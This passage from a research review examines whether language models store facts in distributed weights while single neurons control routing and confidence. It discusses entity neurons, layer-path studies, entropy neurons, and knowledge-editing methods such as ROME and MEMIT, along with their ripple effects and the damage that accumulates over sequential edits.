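The difficulty was finding how the weights encode the list, not the list's length, since 1,500 choices among three sports amount to at most 2,400 bits. Failing to find structure doesn't prove that there is none. The team tested only a few specific hypotheses on one kind of fact, and did not try SAEs, which they expected to clarify the vectors more than the computation that produces them. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer models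 completely.

The result of the look-up was much easier to read than the look-up itself. Once MLP 6 had run, the sport corresponded to a few directions in the residual stream. The team identified the sport correctly 86% of the time by taking these directions from the weights of a single later attention head, without training a classifier.

### Random keys and learned ones

The capacity theorems show that overlapping storage is efficient. This is a reason to expect it in trained models, but it doesn't prove that those models use this particular scheme. The main gap is that the theorems assume keys and answers are fixed random vectors. Nichani and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the whole network uses the embeddings, so no single memory can adapt them to its own task. But training adjusts embeddings and can store facts in them.

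*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied this alternative. In its construction, each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its answers, one for each relation. A small MLP then picks out the answer that matches the relation in the query. For N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs dimension proportional to R log N. The total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory, but most of the information is in the embedding table.

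To see whether training finds this solution, they gave one-layer transformers random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the model could adjust its embeddings, but it needed 512 when the embeddings were frozen at random values. They then replaced all the facts with new random ones, calculated subject embeddings that encoded the new answers, and left the trained MLP unchanged. The MLP still retrieved many of the new answers, so it had learned how to select an answer rather than which answers were correct.

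Here the routing is clearly separate from the content it retrieves, though an entire MLP does the routing and no single neuron has to do it alone. The content is also less spread out than in the matrix W. A fact about one subject is stored across many coordinates of that subject's embedding, but those coordinates don't have to store facts about other subjects too.

The two schemes also fail differently when a model is too small. With learned embeddings, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as giving a person's birthplace instead of their employer. When both schemes were about 57% accurate, these made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings but only 39% with frozen ones. The pattern of errors could therefore help distinguish the schemes in real language models, a test Ravfogel and colleagues leave to future work.

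*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a similar tendency to store facts in the arrangement of embeddings and suggests that this could make knowledge harder to edit.

The evidence from pretrained models is only correlational so far. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from a model's internal vector for a subject to the output vector for the answer. On facts from Wikipedia that the models had already learned, the maps' top-ranked token was the first token of the right answer 53% to 55% of the time in three models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. The maps worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the network, and less well on the initial embeddings.

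That rise after the first layer suggests how the two accounts could fit together. A name like "Michael Jordan" spans several tokens, so no row of the embedding table can hold the facts about him. Earlier layers have to build a vector for him before later layers can select from it. The selection may be simple, but building the vector still requires a look-up in the weights, and Nanda and colleagues could not decode that step in Pythia.

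## Do other models show local control and distributed facts?

The starting point of a look-up may be readable even if nobody can decode the look-up itself. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for neurons that each give access to what the model knows about one person, place or thing. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In this report's terms, entity cells would be access neurons, so they would be evidence for retrieval routing rather than for the intervention routing that Balogh described.

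### A neuron for Barack Obama

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. They wrote prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a number z, which is how many standard deviations it lies above the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. Each neuron's score for an entity was

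S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

taken over the prompts about that entity. The top-scoring neuron is active strongly, and by nearly the same amount, whatever the prompt asks about Obama.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 530,000 MLP neurons in 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of entities. Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't force this. However, their score may favor early layers, because attention has mixed in little of the surrounding sentence there and activations vary less between prompts. The score is also noisy, because they used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z-values of 4.00 and 4.02 scores about 13 times as high as one with values of 10 and 12.

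Yona and colleagues therefore tested these neurons by changing their activations, first multiplying them by a negative number. When the Obama neuron's activation was multiplied by −3, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 caused a substantial loss for their own entity without destabilizing the model. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary. But multiplying by −3 changes a neuron's output four times as much as zeroing it, and reverses the direction of the vector it writes. That could impair recall even if the model doesn't need the neuron.

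Next, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal vector at X to an average over entities. They then set the Obama neuron to

a = ā + s(a* − ā)

where ā is its average over entities, a* is its activation for Obama, and s is the strength of the intervention. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. With the real names in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this standard. With "X" and the right neuron active, it recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. It recovered 1.8% with the average vector alone, and 1.8% with a neuron belonging to another entity.

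The gap is large, but Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. A strength of 200 moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as Obama's name would, which never happens in normal use. The comparison is also too favourable if they didn't try the same nine strengths on the wrong neurons.

Some of the neurons seem to respond to a word rather than an entity. The same neuron ranked first for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, another for Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the measurement was taken at that word. Other cases are harder to explain this way. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, "FBI" and its full form to another, and "Paris" in several scripts to a third.

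A neuron could also pass all these tests while responding to many rarer names, because nobody has tested it on every name the model has learned. The first six layers have about 114,000 neurons in total, so if a model has learned more entities than that, they can't each have their own neuron there. All 200 entities were popular, which fits the theory that frequent and important features get dedicated neurons first. But even Obama's name is rare compared with a signal that is active on a tenth of all tokens.

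The effects were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. In the table below, a neuron passes the activation test if it restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats both controls. Yona and colleagues allowed up to five neurons per entity here, though in Qwen2.5-7B a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 successes.

| Model | Passed the suppression test | Also passed the activation test | Share of the 200 entities |
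|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

OLMo gave the best results of the other model families, but suppressing a neuron there also damaged recall for the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of Qwen2.5, had candidate neurons in similar layers, but their causal effects were weaker. Within a single model, though, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities after Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions.

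### Selecting facts without containing them

When the Obama neuron fires, it adds a fixed value vector to the residual stream at his name. The neuron might contain the facts about him, with the vector itself encoding that he was born in Hawaii and married Michelle in a form that attention can carry to the end of the prompt. Or it might only select those facts, with the vector encoding just that the name refers to Obama and later layers supplying the facts from their own weights.

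A value vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could hold more than 400 facts of 15.6 bits each. That is plenty for one person, so capacity doesn't rule out the vector storing the facts itself. Yona and colleagues favour the view that it selects facts stored elsewhere, and write that the neurons "gate access to distributed factual circuits". But their experiments left all the later layers working, so a vector that does either could have produced the results.

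One test would be to activate the Obama neuron at "X" while keeping every later MLP's output the same as it was without the intervention. If the model still answered "Michelle", the later MLPs could not have supplied the name. If it didn't, they might have supplied the name, or they might only translate an answer that the value vector already contains.

A better test would be to train the model to give Obama an invented spouse while keeping the access neuron's weights fixed. If activating the neuron then retrieved the new spouse, the fact would have to be stored elsewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced the facts in a small transformer but kept its MLP.

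An access neuron should also affect recall of every fact the model has learned about a person, but two questions per entity are too few to check this. Nanda and colleagues' results from Pythia 2.8B are discouraging, because a neuron's effects on different facts about the same athlete were only weakly correlated.

### How many layers does a fact need?

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a name before a model can give a fact about it. They tested two models, each on 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" that the model completed correctly with a single token.

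They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model could stop processing the name. They took the vector at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer, fed it to all higher layers at that position, and checked whether the model still answered "German".

Then they tested which of the earlier layers the model could skip. They passed the output of a chosen layer directly to the next chosen layer. Every layer in between received the vectors from a run with another name, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Starting from the embedding, they made the largest jump that worked, then the next largest, until they had a path of layers that was enough to produce the answer. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end early, to see whether later layers could do the same work.

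| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the second path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

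Most facts therefore need about five layers of processing in Llama and seven in Qwen3, which is good evidence that no single layer turns a name into a fact. The claim that the layers are non-adjacent fits Qwen3 much better than Llama, because two thirds of the Llama paths skip no layers.

It is less clear whether the facts themselves are spread over these layers. A layer can be necessary because it stores part of the fact, but also because it assembles the name from its tokens or converts the result into a form later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but conclude that models store knowledge across several layers.

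The stopping test also doesn't show where the model looks up Merkel's language. It shows that the vector at "Angela Merkel" is enough for the rest of the model to answer, but the rest of the model includes every MLP at the final word, "is". If the vector encoded only who she is and those MLPs looked up her language, the test would give the same result. The method also works with whole layers, so it can't show whether a necessary layer relies on one neuron or thousands.

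The vector at the end of the path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers this vector but replaced the name's vectors in all earlier layers with those of another name, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen3 on 56.1%. In those cases, attention at later words must have read useful information from the name before the model finished processing it. Different parts of the answer may therefore reach the end of the prompt at different times.

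The second paths suggest redundancy, although two paths count as different even if they share most of their layers. Proving that a model stores a fact twice would require two paths with no storage layer in common. For about a third of prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues found at least one working combination that joined the start of one path to the end of the other. Their search tries only the largest jumps, so it may miss many other paths.

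They also caution that the model might never use the second paths in normal operation. The depth of those paths depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received the name's own most recent vector instead of another name's, the second paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, though their lengths hardly changed. Even so, if several sets of layers can produce a fact, the layer where researchers locate it may not be the best place to edit it.

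Access neurons could fit into this process. Candidates in Qwen3-8B cluster in the earliest layers, and the name usually needs processing up to about layer 8, which leaves later layers available to supply facts. But if an early step establishes who the name refers to, the vectors along the path should contain that identity. Hochman and colleagues copied these vectors into another prompt that makes the model write out the name they represent, and recovered the full name for only 12.9% of the prompts they tested in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. The identity may be there in a form that this method can't detect, or the model may retrieve facts without a separate identification step.

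### Control and content in the same circuit

Grammar is a natural place to look for local control, because a signal such as "the subject is plural" has a short description and determines which verb form the model uses. The agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B come from sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They measured the difference m between the logits of the two verbs, and scored a circuit C by

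F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the difference in the full model, m(C) is the difference when all neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages, and m(∅) is the difference when all neurons are set to their averages. A circuit that completely preserves the behaviour scores 1. The circuits mentioned earlier, which contain about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons, scored close to 1. Tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models also produced small circuits.

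Some of these neurons have recognizable roles. A neuron in layer 17 fires at the subject on plural nouns in several languages, and a neuron in layer 29 fires at the last word before the verb when that verb is a form of "be". But the whole signal takes a hundred neurons or more, so it is local only compared with the size of the model. The circuits also cover only one contrast in four sentence templates, and the model may need many more neurons to get agreement right in ordinary text.

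Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-trained version of the model a factual question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five predictions, which left 257. This count isn't strictly comparable with the one for choosing between "have" and "has", because the selection criteria differed, but there is no evidence here that answering "Austin" takes far more neurons.

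From the 257 neurons, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

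The most important "say a capital" neuron is probably the clearest example of a single neuron routing retrieval. Arora and colleagues changed its activation on 50 questions of this kind, and in more than half of them they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to control which kind of answer the model gives. Because it works for many states, it can't be where the model stores the name of any one capital.

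However, the "Texas" and "say Austin" neurons in the same circuit carry content. They were found by the same method and affect the answer just as directly, so being nameable doesn't distinguish control neurons from content neurons. The content neurons are imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". Each contributes to the answer without representing it, as one would expect of a distributed code.

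Labels can also miss a neuron's role completely. Arora and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and found a neuron in layer 21 that contributes when the sum ends in 1. Its contribution was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum with another ending 99.9% of the time. The neuron's automatic description is about the word "and" before lists and doesn't mention arithmetic.

These circuits reveal little about intervention routing, partly because Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand. Those neurons were active in every task and at many positions, so they seemed uninformative about any particular task. A neuron that signals how much a layer is about to change the prediction could have the same activity pattern.

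### Neurons that regulate confidence

The best evidence that a control mechanism recurs across models comes from earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues. They found entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence in all candidates at once, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In the Llama model, setting one of these neurons to its average changed how spread out the predictions were but rarely changed the top prediction. The overlap between this group and Balogh's exception handler goes beyond the four neurons discussed earlier. N1611, another member of his Core, is also among the six neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small.

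Stolfo and colleagues also traced N2378's response to repeated passages back to attention heads in layers 5 and 6, which detect the repetition. When they made three of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in text without repetition. Balogh's account lacks this kind of causal chain, in which an earlier component detects a condition and a later neuron responds to it.

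Neuron N2378 acts as a hedge, generally making GPT-2's correct predictions slightly worse while preventing the largest losses on wrong ones. In one passage about skin treatments, GPT-2 gave "Mesotherapy" a high probability, but the text had the misspelling "Mesotheraphy". N2378 was active and limited the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second type, token-frequency neurons, in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. The most closely studied one, in the smaller Pythia model, suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. The model otherwise predicts common words too often, so this moves its predictions closer to the overall word frequencies. Balogh's Core, which pushes towards "the" and "and", could be doing something related,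 but nobody has tested this.

Regulating confidence differs from controlling whether a layer intervenes. Balogh's checks of layer 11 in GPT-2 Medium and Large don't show whether that kind of routing recurs, because layer 11 is not the last layer of either model.

### Do rare tokens have their own route?

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) makes the strongest contrary claim. Liu studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M by holding each neuron at its average activation and measuring the change in loss. For common tokens, the effects followed a smooth curve from the most to the least influential neuron. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons had much larger effects than the curve predicted.

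If these specialists formed a module, they should be active together. Liu grouped neurons by how strongly their activations correlated and found that the specialists clustered no more distinctly than random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the clustering score was 0.11 for specialists that raise activity and 0.07 for those that lower it, compared with 0.09 for random sets.

Liu also looked for attention heads that might direct rare tokens to the specialists. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Removing the most influential head in GPT-2 XL reduced the specialists' activation by 8.2%, hardly more than the 7.4% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 45.3%. The specialists therefore seem to depend on many heads.

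Balogh predicted that larger models would have a routing program in their last layer. Liu's result is some evidence against this. The five neurons of Balogh's Core fire together almost all the time, and Liu found no such cluster in the last layer of a larger GPT-2. But Liu examined only neurons with unusual influence on rare tokens and didn't search the whole layer for exception and consensus neurons. Liu also measured correlation, while Balogh measured overlap, which can be high simply because neurons are nearly always on.

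Liu's title uses "routing" in a third sense, for attention sending certain tokens to certain neurons. A neuron can select facts or regulate confidence without a dedicated attention head feeding it. The 15 to 20 specialists are a form of local specialization, although nobody has shown what they do. Liu describes the findings as correlational. The definition of a rare token also varies. In one place it is a token in the less frequent half of the sample, and in another it is a token that occurs fewer than 100 times in a large corpus.

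### Which parts of the split recur

Some single neurons in other models also exert local control, with effects that can be measured and named. Entropy neurons appear in several model families, and a single "say a capital" neuron can help select the type of answer in an 8-billion-parameter model. Other control signals, such as grammatical number, take many neurons. The evidence for access neurons is strong only in Qwen2.5-7B, and nobody has yet found Balogh's division into consensus and exception neurons in another model.

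Facts need several layers in both models that Hochman and colleagues tested, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw in Pythia. This makes single-step storage unlikely, but it doesn't show how many neurons hold a fact or whether those neurons also hold other facts.

The least supported part of the claim is the sharp boundary between local control and distributed facts. The Dallas circuit uses both content neurons and control neurons, and a few of either kind can change the answer. No study described here has made a fair comparison, which would take control signals and facts of similar frequency in the same model and count how many neurons each needs to reach the same faithfulness score.

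## What happens when one fact is edited?

If a fact is spread over many weights, changing it means changing many weights, and each of them may also help to store other facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found a formula for making such a change. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one MLP layer as a linear associative memory and writes a new key and value into it. They used it to make GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a physician.

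### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues first used a method they call causal tracing to look for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and saved all the internal vectors. Then they ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the saved vectors to see which ones brought the answer back.

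Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the last token of the subject's name raised it to 15.0%, with the best results around layer 17 of 48. Restoring one MLP's output had almost no effect. The tracing therefore identified a range of middle layers, and editing just one of them relied on a conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact.

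### The update and its interference

ROME changes only the layer's output matrix W_out, written W from here on. It takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The key k is the list of activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of "Pierre Curie", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
2. **Choose the new value.** An optimizer searches for an output vector v* that, at that token, makes the model continue "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". It also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to what they were.
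3. **Change the matrix** so that it returns v* when it receives k.

The smallest change to W that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*. For any other key q, the result is

W′q = Wq + (v* − Wk)(k·q) / (k·k)

If q has the same length as k, the fraction (k·q)/(k·k) is the cosine of the angle between them. A key with a cosine of 0.1 to the edited key receives 10% of the change, and a perpendicular key receives none. This is the same interference that occurs in the associative memory, but here a single edit causes it.

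The update changes each neuron's value vector in proportion to that neuron's activation in k, so every neuron that is active at Curie's name will have a slightly different output whenever it fires. The neurons' input weights stay the same, so the same neurons still fire for the same input.

To reduce the interference, ROME uses a matrix C, which is the sum of qqᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. C records how active each neuron usually is and which neurons are active together. The full update is

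W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

Among all the changes that return v* for k, this one disturbs the sampled keys least, measured by the total squared change in their outputs. It does so by placing the edit in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which are never active together in the sample, and the first has nine times the total squared activation of the second. If the edited key is (1, 1), other keys receive these shares of the change:

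| Other key | Simple update | With the covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), common | 50% | 10% |
| (0, 1), rare | 50% | 90% |

The total squared disturbance falls by 64%, but the disturbance to the rare key increases. The covariance term limits disturbance to typical text, but may not protect a little-known name whose key resembles the edited one.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false statements, to test ROME. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The last column covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as another physicist after the edit to Curie.

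| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same, with the question reworded | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME changed almost every answer with little effect on similar subjects. Editing the few neurons that Dai and colleagues' method selects barely changed anything, which is more evidence that those neurons don't hold the fact by themselves.

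ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, these are layers 3 to 8, and 10,000 edits take about nine hours according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the layer to return v* exactly, while MEMIT accepts some error on the new facts in exchange for less disturbance to the old ones. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of V₁, the solution for one layer is

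W′ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

A larger λ protects existing keys more, but the outputs for the new keys then stop further short of their targets.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest on average, and took this to confirm that facts are stored there. But the two measures can peak in the same layers on average even if they are unrelated for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two measures fact by fact.

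They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the model's 28 layers. Many had their strongest effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit every fact at each of nine layers, and scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

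The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well the fact could be edited there, although it should if editing works best where a fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

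These percentages overstate the result. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had few differences left to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly edits failing at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other goals, such as strengthening a fact the model already knew. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by forcing the correct answer from a noisy name, and even then the layer mattered far more.

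So knowing where a fact is located, at least as causal tracing measures it, helps very little in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because ROME optimizes v* to produce the new answer, whether or not the edited layer held the old one.

Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that a name has to pass through several layers before the model can give a fact about it, and they propose that an edit works by changing one of these steps, which need not be the one where the fact is stored. This is their interpretation of the path results, and they ran no editing experiment to support it. A direct test would be to edit each fact once at a layer on its path and once at a nearby layer that the path skips. If they are right, the first edit should work better.

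The GPT-J results are already hard to reconcile with this explanation. ROME worked in GPT-J even at layer 25, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the name usually needed no further processing after about layer 5. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but if GPT-J resembles Llama, a late edit comes after the necessary processing of the name is complete. Overriding explains a late edit better, because attention in the remaining layers can still read the new vector at the name.

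### What a single edit misses

ROME's high score on reworded questions shows only limited generalization, because the rewordings always keep the subject's name unchanged. The edit depends on the key that this name produces. A prompt that begins with "Seattle" doesn't contain "Space Needle", so it may not produce a similar key. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. MEMIT has the same limitation.

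RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and others published in 2024, tests the consequences of an edit more systematically. Suppose an edit adds the fact that Anna's brother is Ben, and the model already stores the fact that Anna founded a company called Acme. The table shows the kinds of question the benchmark would include, with scores from *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editor of the same name. AlphaEdit, another recent editor, confines its changes to directions that a sample of existing keys doesn't use.

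| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Ben's sister? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Anna's brother? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| The same fact reached from another subject | Who is the brother of Acme's founder? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Annie's brother? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
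| Other correct answers survive | Who is Anna's other brother? | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Other facts about the subject survive | Where was Anna born? | 60% | 50% | 22% |

The three zeros are expected from the update formula. The question "Who is the brother of Acme's founder?" doesn't contain Anna's name. The model may work out in a later layer that the founder is Anna, but by then it has passed the edited layer.

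The exact scores are uncertain. They come from 100 edits to well-known subjects, and not every edit has a question of every kind, so a score of 0% or 100% may rest on a handful of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the same number of edits on a different type of language model, but could compare logical consequences for only eight or nine of them. It also found that a version of MEMIT often failed to install the edit when a name had several tokens.

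Earlier work had already documented that editing one fact often fails to update the facts that follow from it. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), Cohen and others found that methods that change weights got less than half of these consequences right, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *ChainEdit* (2025) notes that logical consequences remain the hardest category.

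One response is to edit the related facts as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this in Llama 3 8B for questions that combine two to four facts. Its average score was 9.4% higher than that of the best earlier method, with the largest gain on four-fact questions. But the researchers gave the editing method the other facts in the chain that had to change, so the result doesn't show that one edit can spread by itself. The score also measures only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one.

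Another response is to treat a fact as more than a single key and value. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that contain the new fact and on questions that require reasoning from it. After five successive batches, performance on earlier edits had fallen only modestly, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had not dropped. This method is closer to ordinary training than to rewriting one association, and it doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact.

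### What repeated edits damage

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that tests of single edits usually restore the original model after each one. Someone maintaining a model would apply many edits to the same weights, so the interference would accumulate. Suppose each edit changes its target's output by the same amount and an unrelated key's output by 10% of that amount, with the changes pointing in unrelated directions. After N edits, the unrelated key's output has moved by about 0.1√N times the size of one edit. That equals one full edit after 100 edits and more than three after 1,000.

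*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this kind of decline in early experiments that used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. As edits accumulated, accuracy on similar subjects fell steadily and the model lost earlier edits. It lost a little over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME. Some individual ROME edits also disabled the model, which gradual accumulation can't explain.

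In *HiEdit* (2026), ROME and MEMIT both score zero after 8,000 successive edits, and the general language abilities of most of the compared models drop sharply after about 5,000. HiEdit's method, which varies the parameters it updates, reportedly keeps those abilities through 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports good preservation of those abilities in Llama 3 8B. Its method multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to them, so the weights can't grow. Both claims come from the papers that introduced the methods.

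The usual measures can miss severe damage. Even recent work such as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) scores edits by whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rewording and whether unrelated answers stay the same. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) added a test of general ability, again using MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. These are four of its results after 1,000 edits:

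| Model family | Editing method | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | AlphaEdit | 27.5% |
| Qwen | MEMIT | 60.5% |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 24.3% |
| Mistral | Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA), aggressive setting | 21.3% |

Three of these models did no better than guessing, yet all of their edits counted as successful and their answers about similar subjects looked normal. AlphaEdit failed on Qwen even though it is designed to protect existing keys. For MEMIT, the researchers estimated the covariance matrix C from fewer samples than the published method uses. A poor estimate could by itself increase the damage, though MEMIT did not break Qwen.

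### Does an edit change routing or a fact?

Balogh interprets ROME differently. He found that the highest-scoring "knowledge neurons" in GPT-2 Small behave like routing neurons, and concludes that "weight edits change routing decisions, not stored facts". He did not test this by editing any facts. His evidence also comes from the last layer of a 12-layer model, whereas ROME edits layer 6 of 28 by default in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues found that the last layer was the only one where ROME did not work well. After that layer, there is no more attention to carry the effect of an edit at the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

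ROME doesn't change the input weights in the layer it edits, so it cannot change the on/off pattern that Balogh calls routing in that layer. It could change which neurons fire in later layers. But the neurons Balogh describes were among the most influential for nearly every fact he tested, so an edit that worked by changing their behaviour should affect many subjects. ROME has only a small effect on similar subjects, which is hard to reconcile with an edit that works this way.

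Balogh's interpretation is more plausible for retrieval routing, where a signal selects which stored content the model uses. After the edit to Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though the edit contained neither claim. The new vector at Curie's name, v*, seems to have led later layers to draw on what the model already associated with medicine.

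But the link between Curie and medicine is new, and ROME changed only one matrix, so that matrix must now store the link, even if the old link to physics was stored elsewhere and is still there. ROME therefore adds a stored association whose output may act as a control signal for later layers. Its success shows that an MLP can hold a fact in this form, but not that training put the original fact in the same place.

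Balogh predicts that edits should "generalize across phrasings but fail across domains where routing structure differs". ROME's 96.4% on reworded questions is consistent with the first half, but would also be expected from an associative memory, because the name and its key stay the same. The failures in RippleEdits don't test the second half, because those questions change the subject or the reasoning required, while the text remains ordinary factual prose.

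In a fair test, researchers would ask about the edited fact in an encyclopedia article, a chat and a code comment, and measure the key at the subject's name each time. If the edit failed only where the key had changed, the associative memory would be enough to explain the failure. If it failed where the key was the same but later neurons switched on or off differently, that would support Balogh's account. Researchers could then force those neurons back to their usual state and see whether the new answer returned.

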